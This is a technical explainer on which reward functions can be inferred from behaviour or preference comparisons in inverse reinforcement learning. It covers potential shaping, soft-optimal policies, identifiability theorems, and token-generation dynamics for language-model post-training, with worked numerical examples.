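# What behaviour and preferences reveal about a reward when the dynamics are known and deterministic

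## What it means to identify a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer writes down a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts from the behaviour and tries to recover the reward. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, but economists had already studied it under another name. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that a standard econometric model of repeated choice, such as workers deciding between job offers, and one common form of inverse reinforcement learning are the same probabilistic model. Later researchers added other kinds of evidence, especially people's comparisons of two behaviours, and the wider field is now called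 reward learning.

How accurate a recovered reward must be depends on its purpose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes between imitating a demonstrator and understanding what the demonstrator wanted. An incorrect reward is good enough for imitation if it leads to good copies of the behaviour, but not for understanding. Most questions about the reward behind a language model are of the second, more demanding kind.

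### The basic definitions

In a Markov decision process, at each step the world is in a state s, an agent picks an action a, and the world moves to a new state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). These probabilities are the dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. A complete description lists the states, the actions, the dynamics, the probability of each starting state, the reward r(s, a), and a discount γ from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

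A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The value function V^π(s) = E[G | s₀ = s] is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and then follows π. A policy is optimal if, in each state, it takes only actions with the highest attainable Q.

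Real agents are rarely that strict, and language models are trained not to be. A soft-optimal policy maximises expected return minus β times its divergence from a reference model π_ref, so at every step it pays β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) for straying. Setting the derivative to zero at a single state gives probabilities proportional to π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β), and hence

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β).

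Here Q* and V* are the value functions with the penalty included, and V*(s) does the job of making the probabilities sum to one. If the reference is uniform, the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness (entropy), and this is the case Kang derives. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give the version with a reference model. Suppose there are two actions, a uniform reference, β = 1 and a gap of 1 between the Q-values. The better action then gets 73% of the probability. At β = 0.1 it gets more than 99.99%. (Anyone who goes to the papers should watch the letter β, which is Kang's discount factor and elsewhere often the inverse of the penalty weight.)

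### Why many rewards fit the same evidence

The inference problem is to find which rewards could have produced the observed behaviour or preferences, given the dynamics and the discount. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the set of these rewards the feasible set. It almost always has more than one member, and collecting more data from the same source does not change this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with recognising in 1998 that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

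A theorem of Ng and Russell shows where the trouble comes from. Let the reward depend only on the state, and write it as a list r with one number per state. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a the table for always taking action a. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r is the value of each state under π, so the inequality means that following π leads to next states at least as good, on average, as deviating to a would. The inequality is linear in r, so its solutions fill a whole region. A constant reward, such as r = 0, gives every state the same value, so the two averages are equal and every policy is optimal. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution.

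Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort these failures by how much they matter. They regard rescaling and shifting as superficial, like switching from dollars to cents. For example, an agent with state rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and one with (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) behave identically in every environment. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent and may do anything, including exactly what an agent with strong preferences would do, so no amount of observation can rule out a constant reward. Amin and Singh therefore do not require an inference method to identify it. The remaining ambiguity comes from the particular experiment, when two rewards differ by more than scale and shift but behaviour in the one environment observed does not distinguish them.

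Soft-optimality removes some of this ambiguity. A soft-optimal agent with zero reward everywhere reproduces the reference model exactly, so anyone who has the reference model can detect the agent's indifference. Behaviour also reveals the reward's scale if β is known. For example, doubling the reward at fixed β raises the 73% in the example above to 88%. If β is unknown, behaviour reveals only the ratio of reward to β. Kang restates the result that a soft-optimal policy still determines the reward only up to potential shaping, which adjusts the reward for each step according to the change in an arbitrary number assigned to the state.

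### Matching the data to the use

A surplus of fitting rewards does no harm if they all lead to the same decision. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this remark into a test. Treat the data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data it would generate, in unlimited supply. Rewards with the same f(r) form a class, and evidence of this kind can never do better than name the class. Now treat the intended use as another function g, which takes a reward and returns whatever one wanted it for: a policy, a ranking, a verdict on a model. Rewards with the same g(r) are interchangeable for that use. The data suffice when

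f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂), for every pair of rewards.

Every class of f must lie inside a single class of g. Otherwise, two rewards that fit the data perfectly would lead to different conclusions. Processing the data cannot narrow the reward down further than its class of f, because anything computed from the data is the same for every reward in that class.

In a small example, a labeller who never errs ranks the three possible answers to a prompt A over B over C. Many rewards fit this ranking, including the two in this table.

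| Use | Rewards A = 3, B = 1, C = 0 | Rewards A = 3, B = 2, C = 0 | Does the ranking suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best answer | A | A | Yes |
| Choose between B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C | The toss (1.5 against 1) | B (2 against 1.5) | No |
| Find the soft-optimal probabilities of A, B and C (uniform reference, β = 1) | 84.4%, 11.4%, 4.2% | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% | No |

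Skalse and colleagues point out that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, which is not enough when the environment involves chance, as in the coin toss. The last row shows that order can also be insufficient when the dynamics are deterministic. Training with a penalty trades reward against divergence, so its result depends on how much better A is.

A less reliable labeller can reveal more about the rewards if the chance of a mistake shrinks in a known way as the gap in reward grows, because the frequency of mistakes then measures the gap. Under the usual logistic model of such mistakes, the labeller prefers B to C 73% of the time with the first set of rewards and 88% of the time with the other. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

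Whether a reward has been identified well enough depends partly on the environment in which it will be used. Suppose that in training, pressing a button always opens the left-hand door. A reward for pressing the button and a reward for opening the left-hand door then fit the same behaviour, and either will do as long as the wiring stays the same. If the button is rewired to open the right-hand door, the two rewards favour different behaviour. Skalse and Abate find that, for each of the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the reward was learnt, but the learnt reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new one.

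### Text generation as a decision process

When a language model writes, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. These are token-append dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The color of the sky", to which the model adds "is", then "blue". Each choice determines the next state. Generation stops at a special end token or at a length limit. The policy is the model's next-token distribution. In video games and robotics, the learner usually doesn't know the dynamics. Sun and van der Schaar describe the dynamics of text generation as "deterministic and known", while the reward is unknown.

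Skalse and Abate show that even a mild error about the dynamics or the discount can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. When each action appends a token, the dynamics are known exactly, but the discount is still an assumption. At γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens has the same return as a correct answer of 300. At γ = 0.999, with the reward given at the end, the short answer keeps about three quarters of its reward and the long one practically nothing. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the common convention, in which a response gets one score when it is complete and zero before that, often with no discount. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) also studies a setting where the reward is nonzero only at the outcome. The return is then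 a single number R(x, y), the outcome reward for response y to prompt x.

Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the optimal behaviour of an agent that runs forever. This equivalence does not carry over to a model's responses, because they end and the model influences when. With γ = 1, an extra 0.01 per token adds 3 points to a 300-token answer and 6 to a 600-token one, so the constant rewards length. A constant added once per response still leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

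*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods of post-training, which turns a raw language model into a finished one. Developers train the model to imitate demonstrations by raising the probability of answers that experts wrote. They also collect comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a reward model R to them, using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people prefer answer y to answer y' for a prompt x with probability σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to increase its score from the reward model minus β times its divergence from a reference model, typically the one that imitation produced. For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic checker. One scheme that the paper reproduces gives 2 points for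 an answer that fully matches the known solution, −1.5 for a partial mismatch and −2 for a missing or unreadable answer, and adds or subtracts 1 point for format.

The training reward is the score that this process actually optimised. The intended objective is what the developers or users wanted that score to represent, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

### The order of work

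Each inference starts with a choice of evidence. Suppose the evidence is a finished model that answers a certain prompt with A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time.

The next step is to state how the reward is assumed to have produced that evidence, because the same 73 to 27 split between A and B can imply different reward gaps under different assumptions. If the model is strictly optimal, it would mix A and B only if their rewards were equal, so the gap is zero. If it is soft-optimal with a uniform reference and β = 1, A's reward is higher by 1. If it is soft-optimal and the reference model already split 73 to 27, the gap is again zero, because training left the split unchanged.

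Once the assumption is fixed, the next step is to work out the class of rewards that fit the evidence. Under the uniform reference, the class contains every reward that puts A exactly 1 above B, so 1 and 0 fit, and so do 101 and 100. The last step is to check whether the class is narrow enough for the intended use. It is narrow enough for choosing between A and B on this prompt, since every reward in it favours A, but not for judging whether the model gets a higher reward on this prompt than on another, because the evidence doesn't determine the level of the rewards.

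## Which reward changes leave behaviour and preferences unchanged

Infinitely many rewards usually fit a given body of evidence. Instead of listing them, we can describe the whole set by giving one reward that fits and every change to it that preserves the fit. The best-known such change came out of attempts to make reinforcement learning faster.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add small intermediate rewards to guide a learning algorithm towards a distant goal, but this can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the reward again on each lap.

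The cure is to take back on the way out what the agent earned on the way in. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. Then add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s'. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this change, potential shaping, preserves the optimal policies whatever the environment.

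The proof is a matter of adding up. Along an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the extra rewards come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears with a plus sign in the first bracket and with a minus sign in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) appears with a plus sign in the second and with a minus sign in the third, and so on down the line. The sum telescopes, and only its two ends survive:

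new return = old return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, the new return is the old return minus Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. If the episode never ends, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, so the same result holds.

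Starting the same sum from any state gives Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) for any policy. All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so the differences between their Q-values stay the same. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too. Skalse and colleagues prove that the Q-values of soft-optimal agents also fall by exactly Φ(s). A designer who knew the optimal value function could set Φ = V*, which would make the optimal value zero everywhere, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead. That is why people who use shaping try to make Φ a rough estimate of V*.

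### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The condition on the final state is easy to overlook because Klassen's statement of the theorem includes it only for γ = 1. The condition is unnecessary when γ is below 1 and the process never ends. An agent that stays forever in a final state with potential c keeps receiving (γ − 1)c per step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is −c, which cancels what the agent gained on entering. But training programs commonly stop an episode as soon as the agent reaches a final state, so the agent never receives the rewards that would cancel this gain.

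*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The reward is 0 for entering one and 100 for entering the other, so the agent should prefer the second. If the potential is 1,000 in the worse final state, 10 in the better one and 0 in the state before them, shaping changes these rewards to 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the worse state for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1), and at γ = 1 the shaped rewards are 1,000 for the worse state and 110 for the better one.

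Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when a time limit cuts it off, avoids the problem. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ's earlier proposal to drop the shaping reward for the last step fails because misleading potentials in the states just before the final ones then cause the same problem.

The requirement that the potential be zero at the end also explains why, in the previous section, adding a constant to every token favoured long answers but adding a constant once per response did no harm. Let the potential be k everywhere except at the end. Shaping then adds (γ − 1)k to each step before the last and −k to the last step. At γ = 1 the earlier steps are unchanged, so the whole change is −k per episode. When γ = 1 and episodes differ in length, no potential that is zero at the end adds the same nonzero constant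 to every step.

### Changes that are harmless in one known environment

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. An observer who knows the dynamics has made such assumptions, so more rewards fit the evidence, because a change only has to be harmless in the one environment the evidence came from.

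Skalse and colleagues catalogue these changes for rewards that depend on the state, the action and the next state. One change, redistribution over next states, moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average the same. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 4 for one room and −2 for the other. An agent that maximises expected return treats the two alike, though their averages differ if the probabilities later change. Redistribution also includes any change to the reward for next states that have probability zero. It does not apply if the reward is a function r(s, a) of state and action alone.

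Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Changes on unreachable transitions alter the rewards of steps that no episode from a permitted starting state can contain, so the agent's behaviour never reveals these changes.

Much the largest family consists of the optimality-preserving changes, which keep the optimal actions optimal and are otherwise free. Formally, r' comes from r by such a change if there is some function Ψ that gives each state a number and satisfies

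r'(s, a) + γ E[Ψ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a was optimal in s under the old reward. The function Ψ turns out to be the optimal value function of the new reward. Read as a recipe, the condition lets anyone choose Ψ at will, work out the reward that each optimal action needs for equality, and give every other action any smaller reward. For a single choice between answers A, B and C with rewards 3, 1 and 0, one could set Ψ = −7 at the start. Then A gets −7, and B and C might get −8 and −1,000, or −1,000 and −8. All that survives is the fact that A is best.

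The word "exactly" in that condition is justified only if the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability. Otherwise, the observer cannot conclude that an action the demonstrator never takes is suboptimal, and the zero reward again fits any behaviour.

### What each kind of evidence fixes

Skalse and colleagues used these changes to work out what various data sources reveal about a reward. They assume unlimited data, finitely many states and actions, known dynamics and a discount below 1. In the table, a fragment is any finite stretch of behaviour, starting in any state, including a single step or none at all. A lottery is a gamble between whole trajectories with stated probabilities. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/β), where Q* is the ordinary optimal Q-function. It makes random mistakes now but evaluates each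 action as if it would make none later, whereas a soft-optimal agent takes its own future randomness into account.

| Evidence | Fixes the reward up to | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function (of a known policy, optimal or soft-optimal) | Redistribution over next states | 3.1 |
| Optimal policy that uses all optimal actions | Optimality-preserving changes | 3.2 |
| Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy, with β known | Redistribution and potential shaping | 3.3 |
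| Trajectories sampled from a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy | The same, plus changes on unreachable transitions | 3.4 |
| Trajectories sampled from an optimal policy | Changes that keep the same actions optimal in the states visited | 3.6 |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every start; unreachable transitions | 3.7 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes on impossible transitions | 3.8 |
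| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every start; unreachable transitions | 3.9 |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Depends on the environment: at least positive scaling, at most any change that keeps the order and sign of single-step rewards; impossible transitions | 3.10 |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least potential shaping with the same Φ at every start, positive scaling and unreachable transitions; the full list is unknown | 3.11 |
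| Preferences over lotteries | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every start, positive scaling, unreachable transitions | 3.12 |

The entry for Q-functions comes from turning the usual recursion around. Since Q(s, a) is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows,

expected reward of a in s = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s')].

Someone who has the Q-function and the policy it belongs to can compute everything on the right-hand side, so only the way the reward is spread over next states remains undetermined. A soft-optimal policy reveals less, because its probabilities depend only on the gaps between Q-values in the same state. Adding any number B(s) to all the Q-values of state s does not change the policy, and potential shaping with Φ = −B produces this shift.

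Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies share a row because the same kinds of reward changes leave each of them unchanged. The two models are not interchangeable, though. The rewards consistent with the same observed action probabilities generally differ between them, because the future values those probabilities imply depend on whether the agent expects to keep making mistakes.

The reward in states that the optimal policy never visits can change almost arbitrarily without altering the policy's trajectories, as long as leaving the visited states does not become so attractive that an optimal agent would do it.

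The entry for exact returns needs an argument that potential shaping is the only change that can escape notice. Suppose two rewards r and r' give every whole trajectory the same return. Take a reachable state s and some fragment of n steps that leads to it from a start. Call the fragment's return F under r and F' under r', and call the return of some continuation from s H under r and H' under r'. The totals agree, so F + γ^n H = F' + γ^n H', and therefore

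H − H' = (F' − F)/γ^n.

The right-hand side does not depend on the continuation, so the returns under the two rewards differ by the same amount for every continuation from s. That amount is Φ(s). The reward for a step from s to s' is the return from s minus γ times the return from s', which gives r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). At a starting state the fragment is empty, so F and F' are both zero, and therefore Φ is zero.

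Q-values rule out potential shaping but not redistribution, while exact returns over whole trajectories rule out redistribution but not potential shaping, so neither is always the better evidence. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity left by most data sources does no harm when the reward is used to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, with the notable exception of noiseless comparisons.

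### When reward depends only on state and action

Language-model work normally uses rewards of the form r(s, a), which changes the table slightly. Redistribution no longer applies, so a Q-function determines the reward completely. Skalse and colleagues add in an appendix that, for these rewards, soft-optimal policies leave the same ambiguity about the reward as noisy comparisons of whole trajectories. This is true, apart from differences over unreachable transitions, if every episode begins in the same state and the dynamics are deterministic, but it needs qualifying where chance is involved.

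An agent's behaviour reveals only the value of things it can influence, while preference comparisons can also reveal the value of things it cannot. Suppose an agent starts in either a sunny town or a rainy one and cannot change which. One reward function gives 1 for a day in the sunny town and −1 for a day in the rainy one, and another gives 0 for both. The agent behaves the same way under both functions, so its policy cannot distinguish them, but a labeller's comparison of a sunny day with a rainy one can. This holds whether the starting state or a later random transition determines the weather.

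### Why mistakes are informative

Noisy comparisons rank above noiseless ones in the table because the frequency of the labeller's mistakes measures the difference in return between two trajectories. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the labeller prefers trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 with probability p, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the return of trajectory 2 minus that of trajectory 1.

With fragments, the observer can also use comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is zero by definition. The log-odds of preferring the step then equal its reward, so a step preferred 73% of the time has a reward of about 1. Noisy comparisons of fragments can therefore determine the reward of every possible step, but this relies on the strong assumption that the labeller can say whether one isolated step is better than no step. If the labeller only compares fragments of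 equal length, a constant added to the reward of every step cancels out and can't be identified. Comparisons of whole trajectories depend only on differences between returns, so a constant k added to every return can't be identified from them either. This shift corresponds to a potential equal to k at every starting state.

How much noiseless comparisons of fragments reveal about a reward depends on which combinations of rewards the environment allows them to compare. Skalse and colleagues construct two extreme cases. In the first, there is a single state with two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice has the same return as taking the second action once, so a perfect labeller reports a tie. The tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their overall scale unknown. In the second case, a first step with positive reward leads to a state where every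 further step earns zero. Every fragment that includes the first step beats every fragment that doesn't, whether that step's reward is 0.01 or a million, so the comparisons reveal only the sign of that reward.

Choices between gambles reveal the relative sizes of differences in value, even if the labeller never makes a mistake. Suppose the labeller chooses between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability q and C otherwise, and we vary q until the labeller is indifferent. If A, B and C are worth 3, 1 and 0, this happens at q = 1/3, and if they are worth 3, 2 and 0, it happens at q = 2/3. The value of q gives B's position between C and A, but not the zero point or the unit of the scale. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard result on preferences between gambles. Skalse and colleagues show that, for rewards, these two freedoms correspond to positive scaling and to potential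 shaping in which Φ has the same value at every starting state.

The accuracy of reward gaps inferred from noisy comparisons depends on the noise model. If a labeller answers twice as erratically as the observer assumes, so that the log-odds are half the true gap, every inferred gap will be half its true size. This error is fairly mild, because the proportions between gaps are still correct. A labeller who picks the worse answer 10% of the time regardless of the gap does more damage, since the observer would infer a gap of 2.2 (the log-odds of 90% to 10%) for every pair, even though the mistakes contain no information about the gap's size.

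A more realistic labeller follows the assumed model but clicks at random on one question in ten. Suppose the rewards of answers A, B and C are spaced 2 apart. The labeller then prefers A to B 84.3% of the time instead of 88.1%, and A to C 93.4% instead of 98.2%. From these rates, the observer infers a gap of 1.68 between A and B and between B and C, and 2.65 between A and C. The order is right, but the large gap has shrunk more than the small ones.

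The gaps between A and B and between B and C add up to 3.36, but the gap between A and C is 2.65. No reward therefore fits all three answers under the assumed model, which is a warning that the model may be wrong. This check cannot detect the labeller who is uniformly twice as erratic, because the gaps would all be halved and still add up.

### One reward for every value function

The entry for soft-optimal policies is the one that applies to a model trained with a penalty for straying from a reference. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the rewards sharing a soft-optimal policy correspond one-to-one with the functions v that give each state a number. For fixed dynamics, a discount below 1 and a policy π that gives every action some positive probability, each v has exactly one reward r(s, a) with π as its soft-optimal policy and v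 as its optimal value function.

To find the reward, start from the formula for a soft-optimal policy, π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β). Take logarithms, substitute r(s, a) + γ E[V*(s')] for Q*(s, a), and write v for V*:

r(s, a) = β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')].

Cao and colleagues prove the case with an entropy bonus instead of a reference model. The case with a reference model follows, because penalising divergence from π_ref is the same as adding β log π_ref(a | s) to the reward and then giving an entropy bonus.

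So there can be at most one such reward. It remains to show that this reward really has v as its value function. The optimal value function must satisfy

V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp((r(s, a) + γ E[V*(s')])/β).

When v replaces V* on the right-hand side, the choice of r turns the exponential into π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) times exp(v(s)/β). The reference probabilities cancel and the policy's probabilities sum to one, which leaves v(s), so v satisfies the equation. No other function does. Let g(s) = (V*(s) − v(s))/β. Cao and colleagues show that in the state where g is smallest, it is at least γ times an average of g over the next states, and hence at least γ times its own minimum. Since γ is below 1, that minimum cannot be negative. The same reasoning at the largest value shows that g cannot be positive, so it is zero everywhere.

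Rewards in the same class can be very different. For example, suppose an agent in one of two rooms can stay or switch at each step. The reference policy is uniform, γ = 0.9, and the observer sees the agent choose each option half the time in both rooms. The log-ratio of the agent's policy to the reference is then zero, so the reward is v(s) − 0.9 v(s'), where v can be any function of the room.

| Step | Reward if v = 0 in both rooms | Reward if v = 0 in room 1 and v = 10 in room 2 |
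|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch from room 1 to room 2 | 0 | −9 |
| Stay in room 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch from room 2 to room 1 | 0 | 10 |

The agent in the first column is indifferent to every outcome. The agent in the second column receives a reward of −9 for entering room 2, 1 for each further round there and 10 for leaving. Both agents choose by coin toss at every step, because in the second case the future value of being in room 2 exactly offsets the differences in immediate reward. Cao and colleagues see this as the basic difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to separate the immediate reward for a step from the future value the agent expects it to lead to.

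We can confirm the size of the class by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives k − 1 independent numbers per state, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n free numbers, which correspond to the values of v, one per state. In the two-room example, the reward has four numbers. The policy gives two and v gives the other two.

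The formula also shows that any two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ by potential shaping. When one is subtracted from the other, the logarithms cancel, leaving w(s) − γ E[w(s')], where w is the difference between the two value functions. This is potential shaping with Φ = −w, averaged over next states. Cao and colleagues point out that for optimal policies in a fixed environment, potential shaping covers only some of the reward changes that leave the policy unchanged.

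Choosing v = 0 gives the simplest member of the family, β log(π/π_ref), which we can compute from the policy and the reference without knowing the dynamics. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the entropy version, the logarithm of the policy, in place of the unknown reward. Under either reward, every state has the same value, so an agent gains nothing by looking ahead. Behaviour in one environment therefore cannot show whether an agent plans or likes certain steps for their own sake.

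Van der Laan and colleagues also prove that the stand-in can be used to compare policies correctly. Moving from one reward in the class to another changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in return between any two policies is identified. In the two-room example, starting in room 2, always staying and always switching both have a return of 0 under the first reward. Under the second, both have a discounted return of 10. Staying earns 1 per step forever, while switching earns 10, then −9 discounted by 0.9, then 10 discounted by 0.81, and so on. The difference between the two policies is therefore 0 under both rewards. The guarantee holds only for the original dynamics and discount.

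### The earlier result in econometrics

Economists had identified this class nearly two decades before Cao and colleagues. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that people's choices over time determine the payoffs in the standard econometric model except for one free number per state. That model predicts the same choices as soft-optimality, but the randomness has a different source. A person always takes the best option, and each option's payoff includes a random, Gumbel-distributed shock that the economist cannot see.

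Magnac and Thesmar also gave a way to single out one member of the class, which is to declare the reward of one action in each state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, this anchor action is replacing the engine, whose cost the economist specifies in advance. If the anchor action a₀ has reward zero, the formula above becomes

v(s) = γ E[v(s') | s, a₀] − β log(π(a₀ | s)/π_ref(a₀ | s)).

This system has one equation and one unknown per state, and it has a single solution when γ is below 1. v then determines all the other rewards.

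Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it limits neither the behaviour nor the preferences that the model can represent. That is fair for questions that have the same answer under every reward in the class, such as which of two policies is better in the original environment. For other questions, the answer can depend on the anchor. In the two-room example, declaring that staying always earns zero selects the reward that is zero everywhere. If the agent in fact earns 1 for staying in room 2, the method returns the wrong reward, and the agent's behaviour will not reveal the error.

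Cao and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for episodes with a fixed number of steps. The value function is zero after the last step, so one can work backwards from there, and a discount below 1 is no longer necessary.

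## What deterministic transitions make identifiable

Some of the ambiguity described in the previous section exists only because actions can have more than one result. If each action has a single result, no other possible result's reward can offset a change to that result's reward. Redistribution over next states can then change only the rewards for transitions that never happen, such as flipping a working switch and staying in the dark.

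Deterministic transitions remove none of the ambiguity from potential shaping. As Skalse and colleagues note, the state and action determine the next state, so γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is a function of state and action, and adding it to a reward r(s, a) gives another reward of the same form for any potential Φ. Whether behaviour can reveal such a change depends on which paths the agent can take and where its episodes can end.

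### From behaviour to returns

With one possible next state s', the formula for the reward behind a soft-optimal policy becomes

r(s, a) = β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + V(s) − γV(s').

Consider episodes with a fixed number of steps. Here π and V also depend on how many steps remain, and V is zero once the episode is over. Set γ = 1 and add up both sides along a trajectory τ. The values cancel in pairs, just as the potentials did in potential shaping, and only the first one survives:

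G(τ) = V(s₀) + β × (the sum of log(π/π_ref) over the steps).

That sum of logarithms is the logarithm of P(τ)/P_ref(τ), where P(τ) is the probability that the agent follows τ and P_ref(τ) is the probability that the reference policy does. Hence

P(τ) = P_ref(τ) exp((G(τ) − V(s₀))/β).

The agent therefore picks whole trajectories as it would pick a single action. Since V(s₀) is the same for every trajectory from s₀, the relative frequencies of two trajectories give the difference between their returns. For example, with a uniform reference and β = 1, a trajectory that occurs twice as often as another has a return that is log 2, or about 0.69, higher.

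*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "weak identifiability" for the case where behaviour determines the returns of all trajectories from the same start up to a shared constant. The paper proves (Theorem 1) that this holds for soft-optimal agents whenever the transitions are deterministic and there is one starting state, whatever the episode length. With several starting states, as in the example of the sunny and rainy towns, each has its own constant.

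The conclusion also holds with discounting, though the formula is more complicated. Kim and colleagues discount the rewards but not the entropy bonus, so trajectory probabilities remain proportional to the exponential of the discounted return. If the penalty is discounted too, as in the previous section, this is no longer true, but an observer can still recover the discounted return minus V(s₀) by multiplying each log-ratio by γ^t before summing.

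### What goes wrong when transitions are random

The exponential formula cannot be extended to random transitions by multiplying it by the transition probabilities. Kim and colleagues call the belief that it can a common misconception and give a counterexample. Suppose that every action in every state leads to a next state drawn uniformly at random, and that the reward is c everywhere except in one state, where it is c + 10. The agent's actions cannot change how often it visits that state, so it chooses them at random to collect the entropy bonus. An agent with a reward of c everywhere does the same.

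Trajectories visit the special state no more often than any other state, although the formula would make a trajectory e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely for each extra visit. The extra reward of 10 therefore has no effect on behaviour, so even the returns of whole trajectories are not identifiable here.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an identity that shows where the missing information went. When transitions are random, the return has an extra term:

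G(τ) = V(s₀) + β × (the sum of log(π/π_ref)) + (the sum of V(s') − E[V(s')]).

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better each next state was than expected. In the counterexample the log-ratios are all zero, so luck accounts for all the variation in return. With deterministic transitions, the next state is always the expected one, so the luck term is zero.

One way to fit a reward is to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. Another, min-max inverse reinforcement learning, picks the reward under which the demonstrator comes closest to the best attainable result. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two methods agree given unlimited data, because the effects of chance in the starting state and transitions average out to zero. In a finite sample they generally don't, so the methods can give different answers. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic,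 the methods agree on a dataset of any size.

### From returns to the rewards of single steps

If we know only that a two-step route is worth 5 in total, we can't tell whether its steps are worth 2 and 3 or 0 and 5. Kim and colleagues call a reward strongly identifiable if behaviour determines the reward of every step up to one shared constant. This definition suits only episodes of fixed length, because if the length could vary, the constant would affect how long the agent makes each episode.

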